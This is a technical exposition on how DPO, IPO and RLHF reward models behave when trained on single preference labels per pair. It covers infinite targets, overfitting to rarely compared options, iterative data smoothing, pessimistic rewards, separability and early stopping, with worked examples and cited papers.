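The DPO half depends on a condition derived by Chen, He and colleagues (2026) in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. At DPO's optimum, each response's average win rate under the fitted scores must equal its average win rate in the table. A higher score always means a higher fitted win rate, so DPO ranks the responses by average win rate, the table's last column, and picks y₄. Solving the condition numerically gives y₄ more than 99.9% of the probability at β = 0.1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already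 proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by average win rate, even when the model is wrong.

IPO also ranks responses by average win rate. If the reference policy is uniform and each pair is two independent draws from μ, the two methods therefore agree on the winner for any table with no zeros or ones. They differ in how far apart they place the responses.

Azar and colleagues' explanation would better fit their general objective with Ψ = logit, which averages the logits, so one extreme entry can dominate. That objective is no longer equivalent to DPO here, because the table doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even under that objective, y₄ has a higher average logit than y₁, 0.82 compared with 0.60. The extreme entry would have to exceed 0.996 for y₁ to have the higher average.

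The methods could choose different winners if annotators compared y₁ with y₂ far more often than any other pair. DPO would then choose y₁, and IPO would still choose y₄ by a very small margin. Azar and colleagues describe no such imbalance, so the table as printed doesn't support the claim that the winners differ.

IPO also does not reliably choose a response that beats all the others. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ, it fails to do so for some preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. With uniform μ, B's average win rate is 0.66 and A's is 0.51, so IPO and DPO both rank B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

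### Why a reward model might help

If fitting single labels requires infinite rewards, RLHF should have the same problem as DPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because the reward model underfits, so its rewards stay well short of the infinite values that would minimize its loss. Developers often regularize reward models as well. Because the policy is then trained on finite rewards, the KL penalty can still constrain it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument. Neither paper tests it by training a reward model and comparing the resulting policies.

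To estimate the size of the effect in the two-response example, suppose a reward model has one free score per response and learns from a single label by plain gradient descent, for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The reward difference reaches 5.9. Fully optimizing the policy against that reward gives y a probability of 0.64 at β = 10.

DPO also stops short of its target if training is finite. With the same steps and learning rate, plain gradient descent on the DPO loss takes the probability of y to 0.74 at β = 10, to 0.997 at β = 1 and to 0.99999 at β = 0.1. (The experiments above used Adam, which rescales its steps, so they followed a different path.) A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, even though the target is 1 in all three cases. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute the reference policy's influence on DPO-trained models to implicit constraints in training,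 and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting.

At β = 10 the reward model helps in this example, since 0.64 is closer than 0.74 to the full-information value of 0.53. At β = 1 both methods give 0.997. How well the reward model protects against overfitting depends on how much it underfits, and reward models can also overfit to single comparisons.

### A bound chosen in advance

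The algebra alone shows that DPO's target from a single label is infinite and IPO's is finite. The experiments can't show how useful the finite target is for a language model, because they involve no prompts or text, and each response's score can be adjusted independently. In a language model, a change that raises the probability of one response also affects many others. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work, and other researchers have since trained language models with IPO.

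The small examples also show a weakness of the target. With one label per pair, it is 1/(2β) for every comparison, whether 51% or 99% of people would agree with the label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes this as a uniform margin of 1/2 in βh, which is too large for close pairs and too small for clear ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1/2 is right only if 62% of people prefer the chosen response. If 99% prefer it, the margin should be 4.6.

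IPO's target is a fixed step from the reference policy, so it also depends on that policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that when the reference policy makes the rejected response more likely, the step must be large enough to reverse the order. If the reference policy makes the rejected response nine times as likely as the chosen one, IPO at β = 1 still leaves it 5.5 times as likely. The chosen response becomes the more likely one only when β is below 0.23. Where the reference policy already matches human preferences, the same step moves the policy away from them. If p* and the reference probability of y are both 0.8, one label for y at β = 1 raises the IPO target to 0.87.

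Developers can choose β by testing the trained model, but that gives one value for the whole dataset. It can't show which of two pairs, each with a single label, should have the larger gap.

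## A reward model misled by one comparison

The underfitting that Azar and colleagues expected to protect reward models doesn't always occur. OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, noted that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one epoch (one pass through the training data). In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace this problem to options that annotators have rarely compared, and propose softening the labels as training goes on.

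### Three options and one unlucky label

The example is a bandit, a problem with a few options and no prompts. Its three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 and a single comparison of options 1 and 3.

The thousand labels give an accurate estimate of the first gap. Option 1's share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the fitted gap will usually lie within 0.15 of its true value of 1. But the lone label favors option 3 with probability 0.27. When it does, option 3 has won its only comparison, so its best-fitting reward is infinitely higher than the other two. A policy trained on these rewards always picks option 3, whose true reward is 0. As with DPO, no finite KL penalty prevents this.

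If the label favors option 1 instead, the policy makes the right choice, but the reward model still gives option 3 no chance of beating option 1, when the true chance is 0.27. The model's loss on new comparisons is therefore very high whichever option the label favors.

### One dataset in eleven

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the maximum-likelihood rewards have an expected loss on new comparisons that exceeds the loss of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. With the same probability, a policy that picks the top-scoring option gives up a full point of reward.

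The probability is over random draws of the dataset. In the proof, each comparison involves options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise. The rare pair appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 0.36, and option 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Multiplying these lower bounds gives about 0.09, or one dataset in eleven.

This is a lower bound because the proof covers only one way to fail. Option 3 may also win every time when the rare pair appears two or more times, and including those cases raises the chance of choosing option 3 to 0.11. The loss is infinite whenever all the labels on the rare pair agree, in either direction, which happens in about 51% of large datasets. Failure becomes more likely with more rare options. If eight rare options have each been compared with the best option once, the chance that at least one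 of them won is 92%, and with 18 it is 99.6%.

More data help if each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. The same paper notes that the maximum-likelihood rewards then converge to the true ones as n grows. In the theorem, however, the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so its expected number of comparisons stays at one. Language data are similar in this respect, since additional comparisons usually bring new responses.

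The example is less convincing as an explanation of the rising test loss. The rare pair makes up one comparison in 1,001, so even a gap of 10 in the wrong direction would raise the average loss by only 0.007. A visible rise would require many such pairs. Language datasets have many, but almost every pair in them has a single label, so any contrast between well-tested and rarely tested items must be in features that different responses share, such as length or topic. The preprint says the example identifies the "root cause" of the overfitting. The published abstract of *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) refers instead to "potential reasons", which is easier to defend.

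### Why one pass through the data helps

Suppose all options start with equal scores and training takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset. The model at first predicts 1/2 for every pair, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same fixed amount. Each option's score therefore changes in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why stopping early works.

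In the three-option example, suppose option 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2 and loses its only comparison with option 3. After one step, option 1's score is 461 units, option 2's is −462 and option 3's is 1. The unlucky label from the comparison with option 3 has hardly any effect, and the policy picks option 1.

Longer training gradually undoes this. With small steps, the gap between options 1 and 2 comes within 1% of its final value early on, but option 3 takes about 50 times as long to overtake option 1. A developer who stops training between those two points gets an accurate gap for the well-tested pair and the right choice of option.

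Early stopping is more like shrinkage toward the starting point than the penalty on rarely compared options that the paper describes. Option 3 ends up above option 2, although their true rewards are equal, because option 2 has had many more chances to lose. The size of the gaps after one step is also arbitrary because it depends on the learning rate. A real epoch has many steps (about 160 for 40,000 pairs in batches of 256), and a network's scores cannot change independently, so the theorem is an analogy for one-epoch training rather than a proof that it works.

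### Subtracting the uncertainty

A more deliberate approach is to lower an option's score according to how uncertain that score is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, call this pessimistic maximum likelihood. The method fits the rewards as usual, finds the set of reward functions reasonably consistent with the data, and rates each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any of them.

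For a bandit, this means subtracting the width of a confidence interval from each score. If we measure scores relative to option 1 in the example, the width shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the penalty is about 32 times as large for option 3 as for option 2. The 2023 paper proves that the resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It also constructs a four-option problem in which the policy based on ordinary maximum likelihood falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset is.

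The guarantee has two conditions. Annotators must have compared the best option often enough, since pessimism would otherwise rule it out along with the untested bad ones. The rewards must also lie within a known bound. For a lone label, the second condition is the important one. Subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite reward leaves it infinite, so the answer is finite only because of the bound, which someone has to choose. A looser bound also weakens the guarantee. If rewards can range from −B to B, the error guarantee contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which is about 5 for B = 1 and about 150 for B = 5.

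Neural networks have no built-in bound on their rewards, and computing a confidence interval for one is difficult and expensive. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that an ordinary reward model outputs one number and gives no principled measure of its own uncertainty. They would have it output a distribution over rewards, and then train the policy on

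−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over that distribution. If a response's reward is equally likely to be 3 or −3, this pessimistic reward is −2.31 at β = 1. It approaches the average, 0, for a large β and the worst case, −3, for a small one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a separate estimate of uncertainty when choosing the best of several sampled responses.

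*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating uncertainty. The method starts with an ordinary reward model, has a language model write several responses to each prompt, and picks the one with the highest score. It then trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference policy's responses while still fitting the human comparisons. A comparison has less effect on training as the score gap between its two responses grows, but the pressure to lower the top-scoring response doesn't weaken, so the two effects can balance at a finite gap. On a dataset of summaries, the responses picked by the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. The balance point depends on the weight given to the comparisons, which again has to be chosen.

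### Moving the labels toward the predictions

Iterative data smoothing is meant to achieve the effect of pessimism without a confidence interval. Each label starts at 1 for the chosen response. In every round, the algorithm first updates the reward model on the current labels. It then moves each label part of the way toward the probability that the updated model gives to that choice:

new label = (1 − s) × old label + s × predicted probability.

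The number s is the label step, which the paper calls β. If s is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.6 after the first round, the label falls from 1 to 0.72, and the best-fitting gap becomes 0.94 instead of infinite. If the model predicts 0.65 after the next round, the label falls to 0.67. Nobody collects new judgments between rounds, so these soft labels reflect the model's confidence rather than how much people agree.

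When a pair has many comparisons, its gap quickly reaches the value that fits the original labels, before those labels have changed much. When a pair has few, the labels change first. The model still predicts about 1/2 for such a pair, so its labels drop toward 1/2 and the gap stays near zero. The method has both of these intended effects only if s lies well between the speeds at which the model learns the rare pairs and the common ones.

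Zhu and colleagues first tested the method on bandits with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons, built like the example in their theorem. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and a label step of 0.001. The loss on new comparisons eventually rose under maximum likelihood, with or without the pessimistic penalty, but kept falling until convergence under smoothing. When they weakened the KL penalty, the policy trained on the smoothed rewards reached the best option, and the other two policies overoptimized, meaning that their true reward fell while the estimated reward still improved. They attribute the failure of pessimism to the missing bound on rewards. They ran only one random seed, although they say the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn.

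The language-model experiments used Anthropic's HH comparisons with new labels. The researchers treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data, as the true reward of any response. They drew one label per pair from that model's Bradley–Terry probabilities and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs at all three sizes, while the loss of the smoothed models kept falling.

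For each method, they then took the reward model with the lowest validation loss and used it to train a 125M language model, so ordinary training already had the benefit of early stopping. Even so, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model, while it kept rising under the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of summaries, test accuracy barely fell under ordinary training and the methods had similar losses, but the resulting language models still differed noticeably in true reward.

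At the end of each epoch, the researchers restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far, because a round of bad labels could harm the model. This makes the loss curves harder to interpret. Restoring checkpoints would prevent much of the rise in loss by itself, and the paper reports no run that separates its effect from that of the soft labels.

### Where the smoothing stops

The paper's own theorem implies that the method would fail if it ran forever. The paper replaces the training rounds with differential equations for the gap and the label on one pair, and proves that the equations have a single resting point, where the gap is 0 and the label is 1/2. This holds even for a pair with unlimited comparisons. Before reaching that point, the gap comes close to the right value if training has run long enough for the gap to adjust but not long enough for the labels to change much.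 The benefit therefore depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. The language-model runs were far outside this range because they used a label step of 0.7, which leaves only 30% of the original label after one epoch and 3% after three.

However, the equations don't quite match the printed algorithm. They use one value y for all labels that favor the first option and 1 − y for all labels that favor the second. The algorithm moves each label toward the model's prediction separately, so labels of both kinds end up at the same value. With a single label, even the paper's equations can settle at any gap where the label equals the prediction.

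We can work out where the printed algorithm settles. Take one pair with one label, small steps, and scores that start at zero. Let κ be the step size for each score divided by the label step s. The gap d then grows at a rate of 2κs(y − σ(d)), while the label y falls at a rate of s(y − σ(d)). Since the two rates are proportional, d + 2κy keeps its starting value of 2κ. Movement stops when y = σ(d), which gives

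d = 2κ(1 − σ(d)).

The gap is 0.40 for κ = 0.5, 1.63 for κ = 5 and 3.36 for κ = 50. By the same calculation, free scores fitted to any set of comparisons settle at the maximum-likelihood estimate with a ridge penalty equal to the sum of the squared scores divided by 2κ. In this simple setting, iterative data smoothing is therefore a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the two step sizes. This result fits the bandit results better than the theorem does, because the gaps of zero it predicts would have returned the loss to its starting value.

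With an unlucky label, the penalty keeps option 1 ahead of option 3 in the three-option example only if κ is below about 2/3. Glickman's pseudo-games between compared pairs would not correct the order at any δ, since they shrink the gap between options 1 and 3 without changing its sign. A phantom player can correct it, but only if ρ is above about 3, by pulling option 3 toward zero while the thousand comparisons keep option 1 above option 2.

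The paper also describes a second version of the algorithm, which keeps the original labels and gives less weight to comparisons where the model's prediction is uncertain. With unlimited data, this version would leave the true rewards unchanged if it reached them. But in preliminary experiments it did worse than the first version and also overfitted. *GRAM* (2025) uses a simpler method, softening all labels by the same fixed amount. It reports that this was critical for training its reward model, which generates its judgment as text.

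### How long reward models train now

One epoch is still the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, advises "1 epoch only!" because reward models overfit extremely fast. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains for only one epoch because preference datasets are small relative to the models. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch but its generative reward models for three.

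Most of these works follow the convention without testing it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested it with a 72B reward model and found that a single epoch worked better than longer schedules. Very large datasets can make a second pass unnecessary. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs taken from votes on StackExchange forums, and used each pair only once.

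In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give the clearest recent evidence that the overfitting persists. They trained 1B-parameter reward models for three epochs on subsets of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which they take as a sign that the models had memorized individual comparisons.

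Their models learned the wrong pairs by heart. Training on a pair increased the model's confidence most when users had rated the two responses far apart, and did much less for close and difficult pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that the model can safely widen the gap on comparisons it already gets right, and the Bradley–Terry loss always rewards it for doing so. (On PRISM, the training loss also included the users' ratings, which would strengthen the pattern, but Community showed it too.)

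Models that predict clicks on advertisements have a similar problem. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) found that these models did best after one epoch, and linked this to fast optimizers and to rare features such as item IDs. An item that appears in only a few records resembles option 3. Weight decay, the usual form of ridge penalty in neural networks, had no obvious effect on the problem, so a remedy that works on a table of free scores may not work in a network.

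*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against the one-epoch rule. The team trained reward models with different base models, data, learning rates and numbers of epochs, and eight of their 18 best models had trained for two epochs. Using such models for reinforcement learning did not inherently hurt the resulting policies.

These findings are compatible with the kind of overfitting in the example. RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether the correct response gets the highest of four scores, so a reward model can still do well if it ranks the responses correctly but makes the gaps between their scores far too large. In the reinforcement-learning tests, Malik and colleagues reported each run's best intermediate checkpoint, which would hide a later fall in quality. A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses may therefore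 gain from a second epoch. A developer who trains a policy on the size of the scores has more reason to check the loss on held-out comparisons before running one.

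## When one label per pair is enough

The small examples so far give each response its own score, so a label is mainly evidence about its own pair. A neural network instead computes every score from the same parameters. If annotators favor concise answers in thousands of pairs, the network can learn how strongly people prefer concision even if each pair has only one label. Single labels may therefore do much less harm in practice than the examples suggest.

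### A thousand similar pairs

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs with one label each. In every pair, one response includes a worked example and the other doesn't, and 80% of people prefer the one that does. Of the 1,000 labels, 800 favor the response with the example. A model with a single parameter w, the extra reward for a worked example, predicts the same probability σ(w) of that preference for every pair. The best fit is σ(w) = 0.8, or w = 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.08. The estimate is finite, even with one label per pair, because 200 labels favor the response without the example.

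A more flexible model could memorize each label and give it a probability of 0.99. To compare the two models, suppose a new annotator labels each pair. The new label agrees with the old one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the memorizing model's expected loss is

−0.68 log 0.99 − 0.32 log 0.01 = 1.48 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss on the original labels | Expected loss on new labels |
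|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One shared parameter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Memorizes each label at 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Memorizes each label at 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.48 |
| Memorizes each label at 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.21 |

A model that memorizes each label with 0.99 confidence has almost no training loss but does worse than guessing on new labels. The best confidence for a memorizing model is 0.68, which Glickman's pseudo-games would give with δ = 0.89. Even then, its loss on new labels is 0.63, because it doesn't use the other 999 labels.

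Pooling also restores the effect of the KL penalty. If the network has to give all 1,000 pairs the same gap, the DPO target is h = 1.39/β, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### Pairs that only look alike

The pooled estimate is an average over the pairs that the model treats as alike. Suppose p* is 0.99 in half the pairs and 0.61 in the other half. About 800 labels would still favor the worked examples, and the one-parameter model would still predict 0.8, with a loss of 0.50. A model that could distinguish the halves, perhaps by topic, would have a loss of 0.36.

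In an extreme case, everyone prefers the worked example in 800 pairs and everyone dislikes it in the other 200. The dataset would look the same, but memorizing the labels would be correct. If no measurable feature distinguishes the 200 pairs, single labels can't tell this case from the original one. Second labels on a sample of pairs could, because they would always agree with the first labels in this case, but only 68% of the time in the original.

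Shared parameters can even link pairs that have no response in common. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) studies models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, and 80% of people prefer a response with both features to one with neither, while 60% prefer a response with only the first feature to one with only the second. The weights must then satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1.39 and w₁ − w₂ = 0.41, so w₁ = 0.90 and w₂ = 0.49. Even though nobody compared a response with both features to one with only the first, the model predicts that 62% of people would prefer the one with both.

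This prediction assumes that the effects of the two features are additive. Li and Xu don't require repeated labels for their results, but they note that without them, choice frequencies don't reliably estimate the probability for a given pair. One label per pair can therefore be enough to fit such a model but not to check it pair by pair.

### When a model can fit every label

Pooling no longer guarantees a finite answer once the model has enough parameters to fit every label. Consider a linear reward model, r(y) = w · φ(y), where φ(y) lists the response's features and w lists their weights. For each comparison, let x = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l), the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The data are separable if some choice of weights makes the reward gap, w · x, positive for every comparison. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights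 minimize the loss.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates the exact condition for a finite estimate: any change to the weights must make at least one label more likely and at least one less likely. Ford's condition is the same test for a model whose only features are the identities of the responses. Data with rare features can easily fail this test. If the responses differ in some feature in only one pair, changing that feature's weight affects only that pair's label, so the best-fitting weight is infinite.

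Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often a linear model can fit random labels. Suppose there are N comparisons and d weights, and every d of the feature differences are linearly independent. Let C(N, d) be the number of ways to label the comparisons that leave them separable. When we add another comparison, there are two possibilities. If some separating weights give its two responses equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can fit either label. Otherwise only one label keeps the data separable. Requiring equal scores uses up one weight, so

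C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short solution of this recursion. Dividing the solution by 2^N, the number of possible labelings, gives the chance of separability, which equals the chance that N − 1 fair coins show at most d − 1 heads. This chance is exactly one half when N = 2d. With d = 100 weights, 150 random labels are almost certainly separable, 200 are separable half the time, and 250 are separable less than once in a thousand times.

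A model can fit labels that follow a pattern more easily than random ones. Suppose the 1,000 pairs also differ in many irrelevant features with normally distributed values. Candès and Sur's formula implies that with an 80–20 split of labels, the data become separable at about 0.375 weights per comparison, or 375 weights. With 400 weights, the best-fitting scores would therefore almost certainly be infinite, even though 200 labels go against the worked example. For a 90–10 split, the threshold falls to 0.255 weights per comparison. In their simulations with 4,000 labels and this split, a finite estimate existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

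A penalty on the weights makes the answer finite again, but Li and Xu point out that the penalty's strength then largely determines their size.

### Scores that grow with the logarithm of time

Training never reaches infinite weights. Once the model fits a label with a large gap d, the slope of the loss is about e^(−d), so gradient descent takes smaller and smaller steps. In the earlier example of a reward model trained on one label, the gap reached 5.9 after 18,000 steps. Doubling the gap would take about 350 times as many steps.

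Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that all linear models behave this way on separable data. After t steps, the weights are approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but if ŵ gets even one held-out comparison wrong, the held-out loss eventually rises in proportion to log t.

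Suppose we give each of the thousand pairs a private weight in addition to the shared weight w. The model now has 1,001 weights for 1,000 labels, so it can fit them all. The shared weight moves fastest because every pair contributes to its gradient. When it comes within 1% of the pooled estimate, 1.39, the private weights have hardly changed. They take roughly 90 times as long to reverse the predictions on the 200 pairs with minority labels. Stopping training between those two points gives something close to the pooled estimate, which may be partly why one epoch often works well for reward models.

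If training continues, the model becomes overconfident about new pairs too. A new pair has no trained private weight, so its gap comes only from the shared component of ŵ, which is 0.60, and grows 60% as fast as the training gaps. When the training gaps are about 10, the expected loss on new pairs is above 1.2 nats. The model's predictions still match 80% of new labels, as they did when the loss was 0.50.

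Soudry and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. This makes sense for a classifier, where only the top answer matters. But in preference training, the size of the gap between two responses' scores also determines the policy's odds of producing one over the other, so following this advice could produce an extreme policy.

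Longer training can also harm the ordering. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study linear models with noisy labels and more weights than examples. They prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if training stops at a suitable time, whereas the expected loss becomes infinite if training never stops. For a broad class of these problems, a model that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to classify new cases nearly as well as possible, while one stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many.

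Early stopping resembles a ridge penalty here. Wu and colleagues compare t steps of gradient descent, each of size η, with a ridge penalty of strength 1/(ηt). They show that the resulting weight vectors differ in length by a factor of less than 3.5 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The number of steps therefore controls the size of the scores, much as δ does for pseudo-games.

The ideal stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so developers have to choose it using held-out comparisons. This method fails for an isolated pair, just as cross-validation failed to choose δ, but it can work when pairs share parameters, because labels on other pairs are evidence about the same weights.

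### From linear models to large networks

A language model has billions of parameters, and preference datasets rarely have more than a million comparisons. The model can presumably fit almost any set of single labels, but Cover's ratio doesn't prove it, because a network's parameters aren't independent weights on fixed features. No network can fit opposite labels on exactly the same pair. Only such conflicts would keep the scores finite whatever the model, and a dataset with one label per pair contains none.

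The results on gradient descent apply only partly to language models. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to the last layer of a network if the features that feed into it have stopped changing and separate the data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth. But Soudry and colleagues also show that the Adam optimizer can settle on a different direction than gradient descent does. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which enlarge small steps, so scores may also grow faster than the logarithm of time.

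The broader lesson, that a network can learn a shared pattern well before it memorizes the exceptions, probably carries over. How long this useful period lasts depends on the network, the data and the optimizer.

### A guarantee for DPO, with conditions

In October 2026, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a guarantee for DPO that needs only one label per pair. They assume that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − α, the expected loss of the trained policy exceeds the lowest possible loss by no more than the sum of four terms:

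- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows;
- a cost for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- eight times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network's scores can match random signs;
- a sampling error of 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α)/(2n)) for n comparisons.

Wills and colleagues clip every score to the range from −B to B, so that no single comparison can add more than log(1 + e^(2B)) to the loss. Without clipping, one confident mistake could add any amount. The cap on the loss is 2.1 nats for B = 1 and 10 nats for B = 5. With 40,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.03 for B = 1 and 0.14 for B = 5. The theorem also assumes that B is large enough to cover the best scores, so someone has to judge how strong preferences can be before looking at the data.

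The complexity term depends on how well the network can memorize labels. If a network can match any pattern of signs with its clipped scores, its Rademacher complexity is B. For B = 1, the third term is then 8 nats, well above the maximum loss of 2.1 nats on any comparison, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for networks that can memorize the labels.

Wills and colleagues also use the result to bound accuracy, which is how often training raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), so an excess loss of 0.03 nats still allows a shortfall of 24 percentage points. For B = 1, reducing the sampling error enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 5 points would take about 21 million comparisons. A policy can also have high accuracy even if training lowers the probability of both responses.

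One assumption is that the log-odds of p* are finite for almost every pair, which means people must be at least slightly divided. This excludes deterministic preferences, the case that Azar and colleagues began with, and so excludes datasets in which everyone would reject the wrong answer in some share of the pairs. Single labels are still allowed, because the condition applies to p* and not to p̂. Wills and colleagues leave deterministic preferences to future work.

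### When no scores fit the preferences

More data can't remove the extra loss from preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure the violation by adding up the log-odds around triangles of responses. The sum is zero when the model holds. For the earlier loop of three responses, where each beats the next with probability 2/3, it is 3 log 2, or 2.08. The extra loss is at most 1/24 of the average squared sum. If we draw responses uniformly from the three, with replacement, this bound is 0.040 nats. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and their actual extra loss is 0.038 nats.

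According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), training on unlimited data in such cases finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Changing which pairs annotators see can therefore change the fitted scores, even if nobody's preferences change. In simulations with 16 items, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.07 to 0.03 as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. When the researchers altered the preferences so that no scores could fit them, the error fell only from 0.10 to 0.07.

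They also prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two sources. The reward is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources produce y. This would apply to pairs in which a large model writes the chosen response and a small model independently writes the rejected one. Training on such pairs recovers how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a response, whether or not people prefer it. A response's reward is finite only if both models could have written it.

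To test how well real comparisons can be pooled, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets, using fixed outputs of an 8B Llama model as features. On comparisons from UltraFeedback, accuracy was 74% after training on HH, 78% after training on SHP (a dataset of forum votes), and 82% after training on UltraFeedback itself. The researchers attribute the differences partly to connectivity, a measure of how well the training pairs cover the ways in which the test responses differ. Even a large dataset gives little information about a feature that hardly varies within its pairs. SHP's connectivity was more than four times that of HH.

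They also credit larger margins between scores, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Their theory concerns margins between true scores, whereas the experiment measured margins between learned scores, which overfitting also widens. The average margins ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If these are on the logit scale, they correspond to predicted probabilities above 99.98%, but the models were right on 74% to 82% of test pairs. The Llama model's outputs have 4,096 entries, so there were about 2.4 comparisons per weight. That is more than Cover's threshold of 2 for random labels but less than the 2.7 needed in the 80–20 example, so the models may have been able to fit every training label.

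## Training pairs that share no responses

A network can pool the single labels on its training pairs when those pairs have something in common. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite extreme, in which every response appears in exactly one pair and has its own parameter. Each pair then fails Ford's condition, so its DPO target is infinite at any β.

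Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimizes the DPO loss if and only if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response a probability above zero, however small. They argue that the setting is more realistic than it looks, because most pairs have only one or a few labels, and language models have far more parameters than their datasets have pairs.

### A fifth response

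Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, a to e, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.2. One annotator preferred a to b, another preferred c to d, and nobody compared e with anything. The table lists the average DPO loss of four policies at β = 1.

| Policy | a and c, each | b and d, each | e | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Mostly a and c | 0.495 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
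| Mostly e | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| Mostly e, losers rarer still | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

The loss depends only on the odds of a against b and of c against d. These odds are 1,000 to one in both the second and third rows, so the two policies have the same loss. Yet one policy nearly always gives a response that somebody chose, and the other nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. The last policy has the lowest loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that each pair has two unknown probabilities, but the loss supplies only one constraint on them.

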